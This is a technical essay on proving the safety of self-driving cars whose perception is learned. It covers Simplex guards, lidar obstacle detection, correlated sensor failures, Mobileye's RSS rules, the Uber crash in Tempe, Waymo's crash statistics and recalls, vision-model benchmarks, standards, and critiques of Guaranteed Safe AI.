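Another approach is to keep good hypotheses from one frame to the next, as in sequential Monte Carlo, the family of methods that Lew and colleagues extend. The network then needs to propose the pedestrian in only one frame, since a hypothesis with a high weight will usually be kept. But if the network includes the pedestrian in only one proposal in a million, 1,000 proposals in each of 20 frames will still miss the pedestrian 98% of the time.

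### When the model of images is wrong

Even with unlimited computing time, the answer converges only to the model's posterior. If the model is wrong about how scenes produce images, drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of the wrong posterior.

Small errors in such a model can compound quickly. 3DP3 and Bayes3D multiply the probabilities of the individual points in a depth image, as if the errors at different points were independent. Suppose a model does this for the braking car's 1,024 pixels, and its probability for each pixel given an empty road is 1% too high. The probability of the whole image given an empty road is then too high by a factor of 1.01<sup>1,024</sup>, or about 27,000. If the correct odds are 9 to 1 in favour of a pedestrian, the model's odds are about 3,000 to 1 against.

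BayesContact avoids this multiplication by averaging the pixels' scores on a logarithmic scale. With the same 1% error at every pixel, the score for the whole image is wrong by only 1%. But Kamireddypalli and colleagues state that their scores are not meant to be exact models of the sensors. The final weights are therefore useful for ranking positions, though a reported 90% may not mean a 90% chance.

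Engineers can also learn the image model from data, as with the generated runway images in the TaxiNet proof, but then a learned component again determines the answer. SIGVISA is a compromise that uses physical formulas for the main features of a signal and learned corrections for the rest.

Advocates of explicit models can reply that experts can at least inspect and improve them. Moore and Russell call this a major advantage and list changes seismologists could help them make, such as better travel-time models. It is harder to find and correct a specific mistake inside a large neural network.

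A model can also allow for its own errors. Bayes3D estimates the amount of noise in each image instead of assuming a fixed level, and treats some points as outliers that the scene doesn't explain. In a test with 19 objects, versions that assumed too little noise misidentified more of them. But if a model can treat any odd group of points as noise, it can also miss a pedestrian.

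## Guards, backup systems and independent sensors

An explicit model of the scene can correct many perception errors, but it can also filter out an unexpected pedestrian as noise. Engineers can instead accept that perception will sometimes fail and add a guard to override unsafe actions. If the guard is simple enough to verify, the whole system's safety may not depend on the network.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide guarded systems into two classes. In one class, called "assuredly guarded", the guard uses no machine learning for perception or for choosing actions, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. An example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system measures its position, and an ordinary guidance system takes over if the drone leaves that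 airspace. The drone is then safe even if its main controller is a very unreliable neural network.

In an "unassuredly guarded" system, the guard also depends on learned perception. A car driving among pedestrians is usually such a system, because conventional software can build only a crude model of a busy street. Its guard may apply a fully verified braking rule, but the objects and positions it checks come from a network. As Bloomfield and Rushby put it, "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". If a network overestimates every distance by 6.5 metres, a guard that uses the same estimates will allow the late braking that causes the crash. The guard that Hunt and colleagues built for reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because it also gets object positions from a network.

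Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. A driverless shuttle bus on its own isolated track doesn't need sophisticated perception. For a car on public roads, engineers can give the guard its own simple sensors, as in automatic emergency braking. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that forward collisions are only one of many hazards, and that tests by the American Automobile Association found current emergency braking useless against sideways collisions at intersections. A simple guard can also create danger. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) describes a car that moves over to leave room for a cyclist until its lane-keeping guard steers it back towards the cyclist.

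### Switching while the backup can still recover

Many guards follow the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. It combines a capable but unverified main controller with a simple, verified backup. In the braking car, the main controller could be a network that drives the car, and the backup could be full braking. Twenty times a second, the system goes through these steps:

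1. The main controller proposes a command, such as keeping the current speed.
2. The guard calculates where the car would be one frame later if it followed that command.
3. The guard checks whether the backup could still stop the car from there.
4. If it could, the car follows the command. If not, the backup brakes immediately.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 26.5 metres from an obstacle. Keeping its speed for one more frame would leave it 25.5 metres away, just over its stopping distance of 25 metres, so the guard allows it. One frame later, the same command would leave the car only 24.5 metres away, so the guard rejects it, and the car brakes and stops half a metre short of the obstacle. A guard that checked only for a collision in the next frame would keep approving the command until the obstacle was about a metre away.

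Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) state the requirement formally in *Synergistic Simplex*. The system must start in a set of states where the backup always has a safe action that leads to another state in the set. For the braking car, this set contains every combination of speed and distance at which the car can still stop in time. If the guard also never approves an unsafe action, every action the system takes is safe, because it has either passed the guard's check or come from the backup.

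This proof makes no assumptions about the main controller. It does assume that the guard has a suitable backup and either the true distance to the obstacle or an estimate with a known limit on its error. Full braking works for a car approaching a parked lorry, but an aircraft needs a different backup because it can't stop in mid-air.

In their newer design, Bansal and colleagues add a step before the backup takes over. The guard sends the main controller the constraint that the command violates, for example where the obstacle is, and requests a new plan. In simulations with an obstacle that the main system had missed, the car with this added step completed its route in 29 of 39 runs instead of having to stop.

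### Detecting obstacles with geometry

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) built a guard that finds obstacles without machine learning. The guard doesn't have to identify an obstacle to avoid it. It needs only the obstacle's distance and the part of the road it blocks, which lidar and some trigonometry can provide.

The lidar has dozens of lasers stacked vertically, each at a slightly different angle. On a flat road, each successive beam hits the ground farther away, and the line between consecutive points is level. If two successive beams hit an upright obstacle, the line between those points is vertical. The program reports an obstacle wherever the angle of the line changes by more than 10 degrees.

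The program can't miss an upright obstacle that two beams hit. Suppose the line from the last point on the ground to the first point on the obstacle rises at an angle of α degrees. The next line, between the two points on the obstacle, rises at 90 degrees. The angle therefore changes first by α and then by 90 − α. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one of them is 45 degrees or more, far above the threshold. The beams spread apart with distance, so an obstacle further away has to be taller for detection to be guaranteed. Bansal and colleagues extend the analysis to sloping obstacles, gaps beneath an obstacle, hills and measurement noise.

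The result is a guaranteed detection distance for obstacles of a given height. From this, engineers can calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop for a stationary obstacle:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the braking deceleration, L the computing delay and D the distance available for stopping. For the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high, the maximum speed in the simulation was 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 km/h. At the simulated braking rate of 7.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance from that speed is only about 21 metres, although the lidar had a range of 100 metres. A lidar with more lasers would allow a higher speed.

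The guard was tested in simulation by hiding a stationary vehicle from the main driving software. Below the speed limit, the guarded car did as well as in the ideal case, where it braked from the start of the run. Above the limit, it crashed more often than in the ideal case.

The program also did well on real lidar recordings from Waymo, as the group had reported in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022). In 16 clear-weather scenes, 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision, and an automatic comparison confirmed that the program had detected 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or in the wrong place, and in 10 the program had split a vehicle into more than one object. These results are encouraging, though the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves, and the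 count can include the same vehicle in many successive frames.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't apply to a pedestrian who steps into the road or to an oncoming car. The program can also miss a thin sheet seen edge-on, or a surface that is transparent or that reflects or absorbs too much laser light. Bad weather is a more common problem. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze reduces the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.

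In haze, the simulated lidar's range would fall from 100 metres to 10, and the speed limit would fall to about 12 metres per second. In dense fog, the range would be 1 metre, and there would be no guarantee at any speed, because the program needs at least one point on the ground before the obstacle and the lowest beam normally reaches the ground 3.9 metres ahead. The guard would also have to determine the lidar's current range, which the researchers leave to other work.

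This guard still relies on an assumption about perception, but engineers can state it in terms of heights, distances and visibility. That makes it much easier to check than an assumption about which pixel patterns a network will recognise.

### False alarms and a learned lane detector

The proof is about missed obstacles, not false alarms. The full program includes steps to reduce false alarms, which Bansal and colleagues acknowledge their analysis leaves out. A filter that discards false alarms might also discard a real obstacle, so the proof covers the core of the detector but not the full program the car would use.

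The guard can also brake for real obstacles that aren't in the way. In the 2026 simulations, the researchers put an obstacle in the neighbouring lane and had the main system miss it. The car was in no danger, but it completed only 1 of 10 runs with the original guard and 7 of 10 with the newer one. Completed runs with the newer guard took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the unguarded car.

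The newer guard does this using lane markings detected by the main system's neural network. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest. But the guard now depends on a learned component, and may not brake for an obstacle if the network places it in the wrong lane.

Bansal and colleagues reply that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes, and that their original guarantee never covered a lane-detection failure. This is true, but their analysis shows that the newer guard can offer less protection than the old one when lane and obstacle detection fail together. They treat the two as independent because neither output feeds into the other. In their driving experiments, however, both outputs came from the same trained model and sensor data, so a single cause, such as glare, could make both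 fail. The newer system is unassuredly guarded by Bloomfield and Rushby's definition.

Conventional perception is easier when engineers know what the surroundings should look like. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the lidar method to an air taxi. The guard can detect an obstacle on the landing pad by calculating how far away the pad should be and comparing this with the lidar's measurement.

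### Predicting the next observation

If a guard has to use learned perception, engineers can at least check whether successive observations fit together. Jha and colleagues propose a system that keeps a model of its surroundings, uses it to predict the next sensor readings, and compares the prediction with the actual readings. The system corrects the model slightly when the difference is small, but treats a large difference as a surprise and has a slower reasoning component look for the cause.

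Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its model puts the obstacle 50 metres away. The next estimate should be 49 metres. If the network outputs 57, that estimate is suspect, and the car can use its predicted distance for a few frames while it checks other sensors.

Surprise can also reveal something the network doesn't recognise. If an overturned truck hides vehicles that the car was tracking, their disappearance is a surprise even if the network fails to detect the truck. The reasoning component can then change the model, stop using a sensor for a while, or move the car. If the sun is dazzling the camera, for example, the car could move into the shade of a nearby truck.

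Jha and colleagues argue that such reasoning only makes the model more cautious. This is convincing when the system adds a possible vehicle behind a truck that blocks its view. It is less convincing in another of their examples, where a network detects a bicycle on a motorway and the reasoning component reclassifies it as a picture on the back of a van because local rules ban bicycles there. If someone really is cycling on the motorway, the system will predict the cyclist's movement as if it were a van's.

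The bigger weakness is that consistent errors cause no surprise. Jha and colleagues give the example of a system that is blind to red cars. Its model contains no red cars, so it predicts none, and the sensors detect none until the system hits one. A distance network that always overestimates by 6.5 metres also causes no surprise. As the obstacle gets closer, the network outputs 56.5, 55.5 and 54.5 metres, and each estimate matches the prediction.

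Jha and colleagues propose looking for such errors before deployment, in a few million miles of simulated driving, where the true scene is always known. This is more realistic than trying to find every rare failure, because a systematic error affects a whole class of situations. But the simulation has to include the right situations and reproduce how real sensors respond to them. Waite and colleagues describe a small racing car that had accidents because its simulated lidar left out reflections.

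The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment. *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models* later presented a monitor based on the same idea. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) adds that ambiguous or unfamiliar inputs should also trigger the slower reasoning.

### Two channels and their shared failures

A second sensor can expose an error that the first makes consistently. Suppose a car has two perception channels, such as a camera with its network and a lidar with its own software. Each misses an obstacle on 1 in 10,000 occasions, and the car brakes if either one reports an obstacle. If the misses are independent, both channels fail together with probability

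0.0001 × 0.0001 = 10<sup>−8</sup>

But if 1% of each channel's misses are shared with the other, the probability is about 0.0001 × 0.01 = 10<sup>−6</sup>, which is 100 times higher than if the misses were independent. Improving each channel separately then hardly helps, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared misses.

A proof that relies on one such channel covers only 2.7% of half-hour drives, by the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues. Two independent channels would raise coverage to 99.96%, so redundancy is a natural way to make the guarantee useful. If the two channels shared 1% of their failures, about 3.6% of drives would remain uncovered instead of 0.04%.

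Bloomfield and Rushby reply that engineers have no feasible way to validate independence and no strong reason to believe in it, since some situations are hard for any perception system. They call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". Simple arithmetic supports their point about validation. To come close to 10<sup>−8</sup>, engineers would have to show that at most about 1 in 10,000 misses is shared. Even if they never found a shared miss, they would need about 30,000 misses from one channel, which takes 300 million occasions. Showing that at most 1% are shared takes only about 300 misses, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that engineers can justify this kind of modest confidence.

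Channels can fail together even if they don't influence each other. Suppose that 1% of driving takes place in fog, where each channel independently misses 1% of obstacles, and that neither misses anything in clear weather. Each channel's overall miss rate is then 1 in 10,000, as before. But both miss the same obstacle with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10<sup>−6</sup>, because their misses are concentrated in the same conditions.

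Engineers can include such dependence in their calculations. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) compares a statistical model that does this, the beta-binomial model, with one that assumes independence. The beta-binomial model gives a more realistic figure, but engineers still have to estimate how strong the dependence is. According to the paper, a fully independent second channel for a function as complex as automatic emergency braking is typically not economically feasible.

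Different kinds of sensor should fail together less often than two networks that receive the same images. In 2020, Jha, Rushby and Shankar considered it plausible that sensors relying on different physical effects fail independently. This is reasonable for causes such as darkness, which blinds a camera but not a lidar, but much less so for heavy fog or a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van.

Some tasks may have no second sensor. A lidar can confirm that there is a traffic light ahead, but not that it is red. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors.

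Redundancy can also increase false alarms. If each channel raises a false alarm every 100 hours, a car that brakes when either one does will brake unnecessarily about every 50 hours. Requiring both channels to agree would prevent most of these alarms, but then the car would miss an obstacle whenever either channel missed it.

### Proved driving rules and two views of the road

Mobileye, a driving-technology company, bases its safety argument on this combination of proof and redundancy. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules. The rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident, and that there would be no accidents if everyone followed them. They can't guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because other drivers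 can still crash into it.

The rule for following another vehicle requires a distance of at least

d = v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½aρ² + (v<sub>r</sub> + aρ)²/(2b) − v<sub>f</sub>²/(2B)

Here v<sub>r</sub> and v<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the rear vehicle's response time. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the front vehicle brakes at its maximum rate, B, while the rear vehicle accelerates at rate a until it responds and then brakes at only b. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

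For example, two vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second. The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. The required distance is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel, and converted the model into code in a way that preserves the proof.

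This proof, like the one about the braking car, assumes the measured distance is correct. If perception overestimates the distance by 6.5 metres, the car can appear to obey the rule when it is only 23 metres behind the vehicle ahead.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately from planning. They aim for no more than one fatality in a billion hours of driving, which is too rare to demonstrate on the road, so they prove the planning rules and test perception on recorded data. They acknowledge that a car's actions can affect what its sensors record, but argue that developers can compensate by modifying the recordings. They say about 100,000 hours of data are enough if the car has at least two independent subsystems to detect each object.

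If two subsystems fail independently, engineers need far less test data to show that both rarely fail together. If each fails once in about 32,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers could confirm each subsystem's rate with roughly 95,000 hours of data without a failure. But if 1% of the failures were shared, both would fail together about once in 3 million hours, some 300 times more often than the target allows.

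Mobileye's later design splits perception into two channels to keep their failures separate. According to Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy*, one channel uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each builds its own complete model of the surroundings, and the system applies RSS to each model separately. Mobileye's *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* argues that fusing all the sensors makes the ride more comfortable but less safe. When the channels disagree, further logic must choose between them. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) explains that this logic depends on the last moment at which each channel could still intervene safely.

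Bloomfield and Rushby criticise RSS as a second line of defence because it relies on the same model of the surroundings as the main system. If perception misses a pedestrian, neither system can respond to the danger. Mobileye's separate channels are a serious answer to this criticism because an error in one no longer automatically affects the other, but they don't answer the objection about independence. Bloomfield and Rushby expect separate models to improve safety but don't consider the resulting system assured. They also warn that disagreements between the models can cause false alarms.

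### Using redundancy to spare the backup

Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend redundancy, but for a less demanding purpose. In their example, a nuclear power station has an operational system that runs the plant efficiently, a second system that intervenes if the plant approaches its safety limits, and a third that shuts the plant down if it exceeds them. The safety case depends on the shutdown system, which engineers verify to a very high standard. The second system mainly prevents unnecessary shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

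A self-driving car could have a similar arrangement. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and is prepared to drive over it. The verified backup can't identify the object, so it would brake hard at the last moment. A second learned system, which also treats the object as an unknown obstruction, could have the car change lanes well before that. If this second system fails, the backup still brakes. Engineers therefore need only modest evidence that emergency stops will be rare enough for passengers and other drivers to accept, and don't need to prove that the two learned systems fail independently. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a related design, in which several learned perception models vote and the car can switch to a separate perception path that doesn't use AI.

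The backup has to cover every important hazard, which a single simple detector probably can't do. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several verified backups, each for a narrow set of conditions. In dense traffic, for example, a forward-facing radar could trigger emergency braking, while on a motorway, cameras with conventional software could look further ahead and control the car's speed. Another component would have to recognise the current conditions and select the right backup. Bloomfield and Rushby think this component may be simple enough to build without machine learning, but if it selects the motorway backup in a crowded street, that backup may react to the wrong danger even though it has been verified.

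## What crashes, driving records and perception tests show

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

The car resembled a hybrid system because its perception software combined lidar, radar and camera data into a list of classified objects, then used explicit rules to predict where each object would go and plan around it. But Uber was still developing the software and relied on a human operator in the driver's seat as the main safeguard, so the crash did not test a verified core.

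### The Uber crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 20 metres per second (45 mph) when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact.

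| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
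| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software tracked her until the crash but never predicted that she would cross in front of the car. It based each prediction on the object's past positions and on a typical goal for its class. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored all the earlier positions, even though they would have shown her moving sideways regardless of her classification. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

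At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to then hold off braking for one second, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, either the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator to take over, but it gave the operator no alert. She had spent most of the last six seconds before impact looking down towards her phone.

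Uber had also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly the braking force could build up. If braking within these limits couldn't prevent a collision, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres away from her and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Police estimated that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which gives a stopping distance of 19.3²/(2 × 9), or about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to respond, but this rough calculation suggests that immediate full braking might have stopped the car just in time, or at least made the impact much slower. If the car had started braking at once but within Uber's limits, it would still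 have hit her at about 35 mph.

Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Uber and Volvo had considered Uber's driving system and Volvo's emergency braking incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's.

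The NTSB named the distracted operator as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The perception system did make misclassifications, but they became deadly because of rules that engineers had written, so the crash was not simply a failure of perception.

### What a proof about the planner would have changed

A proof that the planner followed its design would not have changed the outcome, because the planner did follow its design. A proof that the car avoids every object whose path it predicts correctly would not have helped either, because the prediction was wrong.

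It would have helped if engineers had tried to prove that the car never hits a pedestrian whose position it knows. The attempt would have failed because of cases such as a person crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. The proof would also have had to account for the one-second delay, during which a car at this speed travels 20 metres.

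Engineers could have made the planner safe without relying on classification by assuming that any object might move in any direction at walking speed, but the car would then have had to slow down for almost anything it passed in the next lane. Within Uber's braking limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop, even without the delay. At full speed, the car covers that distance in about two seconds, and in that time a person can walk about 3 metres, nearly the width of a lane. With better brakes, a lower speed or reliable classification, the car would have to slow down less often.

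After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, and to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and kept Volvo's system active. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at its new maximum test speed of 25 mph. In its own simulation of the crash, a later version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Most of these changes affected rules that engineers could have analysed before the crash. Uber's cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times without the company fixing those rules.

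### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo's cars are further from the design in which a verified core sits behind a learned front end. They use a large learned model and a separate layer that checks its plans, and they can ask a human agent for information in unusual situations. Their driving record is evidence about this whole arrangement and Waymo's testing, not about the value of a proof.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. It also calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, about 3 instead of 58. The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault and injuries to people outside the car.

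| Area | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The reduction varies between cities mainly because the human crash rates do. Those rates are partly estimates, because Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, the overall reduction would be about 74%. However, crashes in which an airbag deployed, for which Waymo makes no such adjustment, also fell by 82%.

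The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, also found that the cars crash less often than people. Its study *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counted 64 crashes serious enough that police would normally have recorded them, in about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS researchers decided which crashes met that standard.

The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. It excludes freeways because Waymo's cars have driven too few miles on them, and it covers only cities without appreciable snowfall. Waymo also has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

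Waymo combines the results of all its software versions, so a bad update can have little effect on the total. Suppose an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, and they covered 10 million of the miles with it. That would add about 31 injury crashes, but the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 79%. The fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it could cover that distance within weeks. Waymo relies on its safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough, and treats the crash data as a later check.

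The record also doesn't measure how often perception errs, because most perception errors are harmless and some crashes have other causes. An engineer therefore can't use the 82% figure to show that a perception assumption holds.

### Closed lanes and flooded roads

Injury statistics can miss incidents like Waymo's in 2026. On 20 April, an empty car encountered a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. NHTSA wrote in its recall summary, reproduced in *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), that the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. The slowing suggests that the car had detected something, so the failure may have been in judging the depth or deciding what to do. While working on a permanent fix, Waymo narrowed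 the operational design domain instead of correcting perception, by updating its maps and restricting driving in bad weather.

In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because they could drive into closed freeway construction zones. American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports at least 13 such cases, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. It gives two causes. Sometimes the software failed to detect the closure signs, which is a perception error. In other cases, it prioritized avoiding other hazards, which is a planning error. The article doesn't break down the cases by cause.

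Waymo began updating its software on 16 June to detect construction zones and avoid entering them, and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). But on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

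California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways on 11 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the incidents at the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance.

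Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars for two faults: entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Missing the lane closure signs was clearly a failure of perception. The second fault may not be, because a car that stops and then sets off again may have misread the officer's gesture, or understood it and applied the wrong rule.

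The ban is consistent with the 82% figure, which excludes freeways and counts only crashes with injuries. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone doesn't change the figure, even if it endangers workers.

These incidents also show a limit of guards that check for physical obstacles. An empty closed lane contains no obstacle for lidar to detect, so such a guard would classify it as safe to drive in. The car has to interpret the signs and cones correctly, and no proof about the planner can establish that it does.

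### Tests of general vision models

Some hybrid designs, such as the proposed screw-fastening robot, use a general vision-language model as the perception module. Recent tests of such models are therefore relevant, even though they measure how well the models answer questions about images rather than how well they drive.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants to check whether a model is right consistently. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers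 across the test, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text.

The lower score may reflect accumulated errors rather than a new weakness. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97<sup>4</sup>). The five best models also got at least one correct answer in every group, which suggests that most of their errors were intermittent, and a hybrid system tolerates such errors more easily. But Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often models misread ordinary scenes.

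Other errors are persistent. In one example from *HumanSightBench* (2026), a person's head faces the camera but their eyes look to the left. Four models from different developers each answered, three times out of three, that the person was looking towards the observer. The researchers chose the example because all four models failed it, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. But it does show that asking again, or adding a second model as a separate channel, doesn't always help. The researchers also caution that a wrong answer may not come from perception, and that a model can give the right answer while pointing to the wrong part of the image. A test that scores only answers would miss this, just as it would miss a reasoning shortcut.

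Models' performance varies greatly with the task. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), the best model solved 9 of 85 problems (11%), such as counting separate regions in an image, while people solved 96%. Newer models may do better. In *FlowBench* (November 2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6% of questions about whether an object is within a certain distance, which is close to what the braking car needs to judge. People scored 71.3%, though on a different set of questions. A model can thus be better than people at estimating distances and still be unreliable at counting or reading someone's gaze, so engineers need to test the particular symbols their core uses.

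### What standards and regulators require

When the NTSB investigated the Uber crash, the United States had no binding federal safety standard for automated driving. Developers could choose to send NHTSA a safety self-assessment, which it neither approved nor rejected. The main standards and proposals since then are more demanding, but none generally requires a formal proof about a perception network.

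UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, first appeared in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It asks developers to write a safety case for the whole system and have it independently assessed. The case has to address how perception could fail and whether the training data are adequate. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate or prescribe a design, so a developer could use a proof, test results or a guard as evidence. For learned perception, most of the evidence will in practice come from testing.

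ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which the International Organization for Standardization can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. Under it, developers derive requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements. For the braking car, one such requirement could be that the network never overestimates a distance by more than 3.5 metres. Developers then need evidence that their data are suitable and that the component meets its requirements, and they must keep monitoring it after release. They can also design the system so that the network has less to achieve, for example by adding a monitor or a second channel.

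The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal builds on earlier guidance that introduced "learning assurance", a counterpart to the strict development process for conventional aircraft software. Applicants must define the conditions in which a network will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They must also show that the network works on new data and that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. Formal verification can help with the last point, but testing and control of the development process provide most of the evidence.

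The proposal covers only AI that assists people or works with them, so an aircraft that used a camera and a neural network to taxi without human supervision would be outside its scope.

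## Whether a conditional guarantee is worth having

Since standards and regulators don't generally require a proof about the core, developers must decide whether one is worth the effort. Critics say a guarantee that relies on an assumption about perception leaves out the hardest part of the problem. Advocates reply that every safety argument depends on assumptions, and that with this one people at least have to write them down.

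### Proofs about a simplified world

Much of the argument concerns the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues that a powerful AI system should come with a proof, relative to a model of the world, that it meets a safety specification. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (January 2025) calls two critiques the most substantive.

Andrew Dickson argued in August 2024 that proofs apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that its onboard software had no internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing or about what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson adds that a proof about a real event needs detailed data about the starting conditions, which engineers often can't get. The proof for the braking car has the same gap, because it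 assumes the distance estimate is correct.

The other critique is *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a software-testing tool that about a million developers use. He argues that even a small modern AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. A world model does not solve this, he says, because developers then have to show that it matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they worked out directly what could go wrong. He values formal verification as one method among several, but objects to papers that promise too much.

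His point about size applies to many perception networks but not to the braking rule, which is one line of arithmetic. His point about world models is harder to answer.

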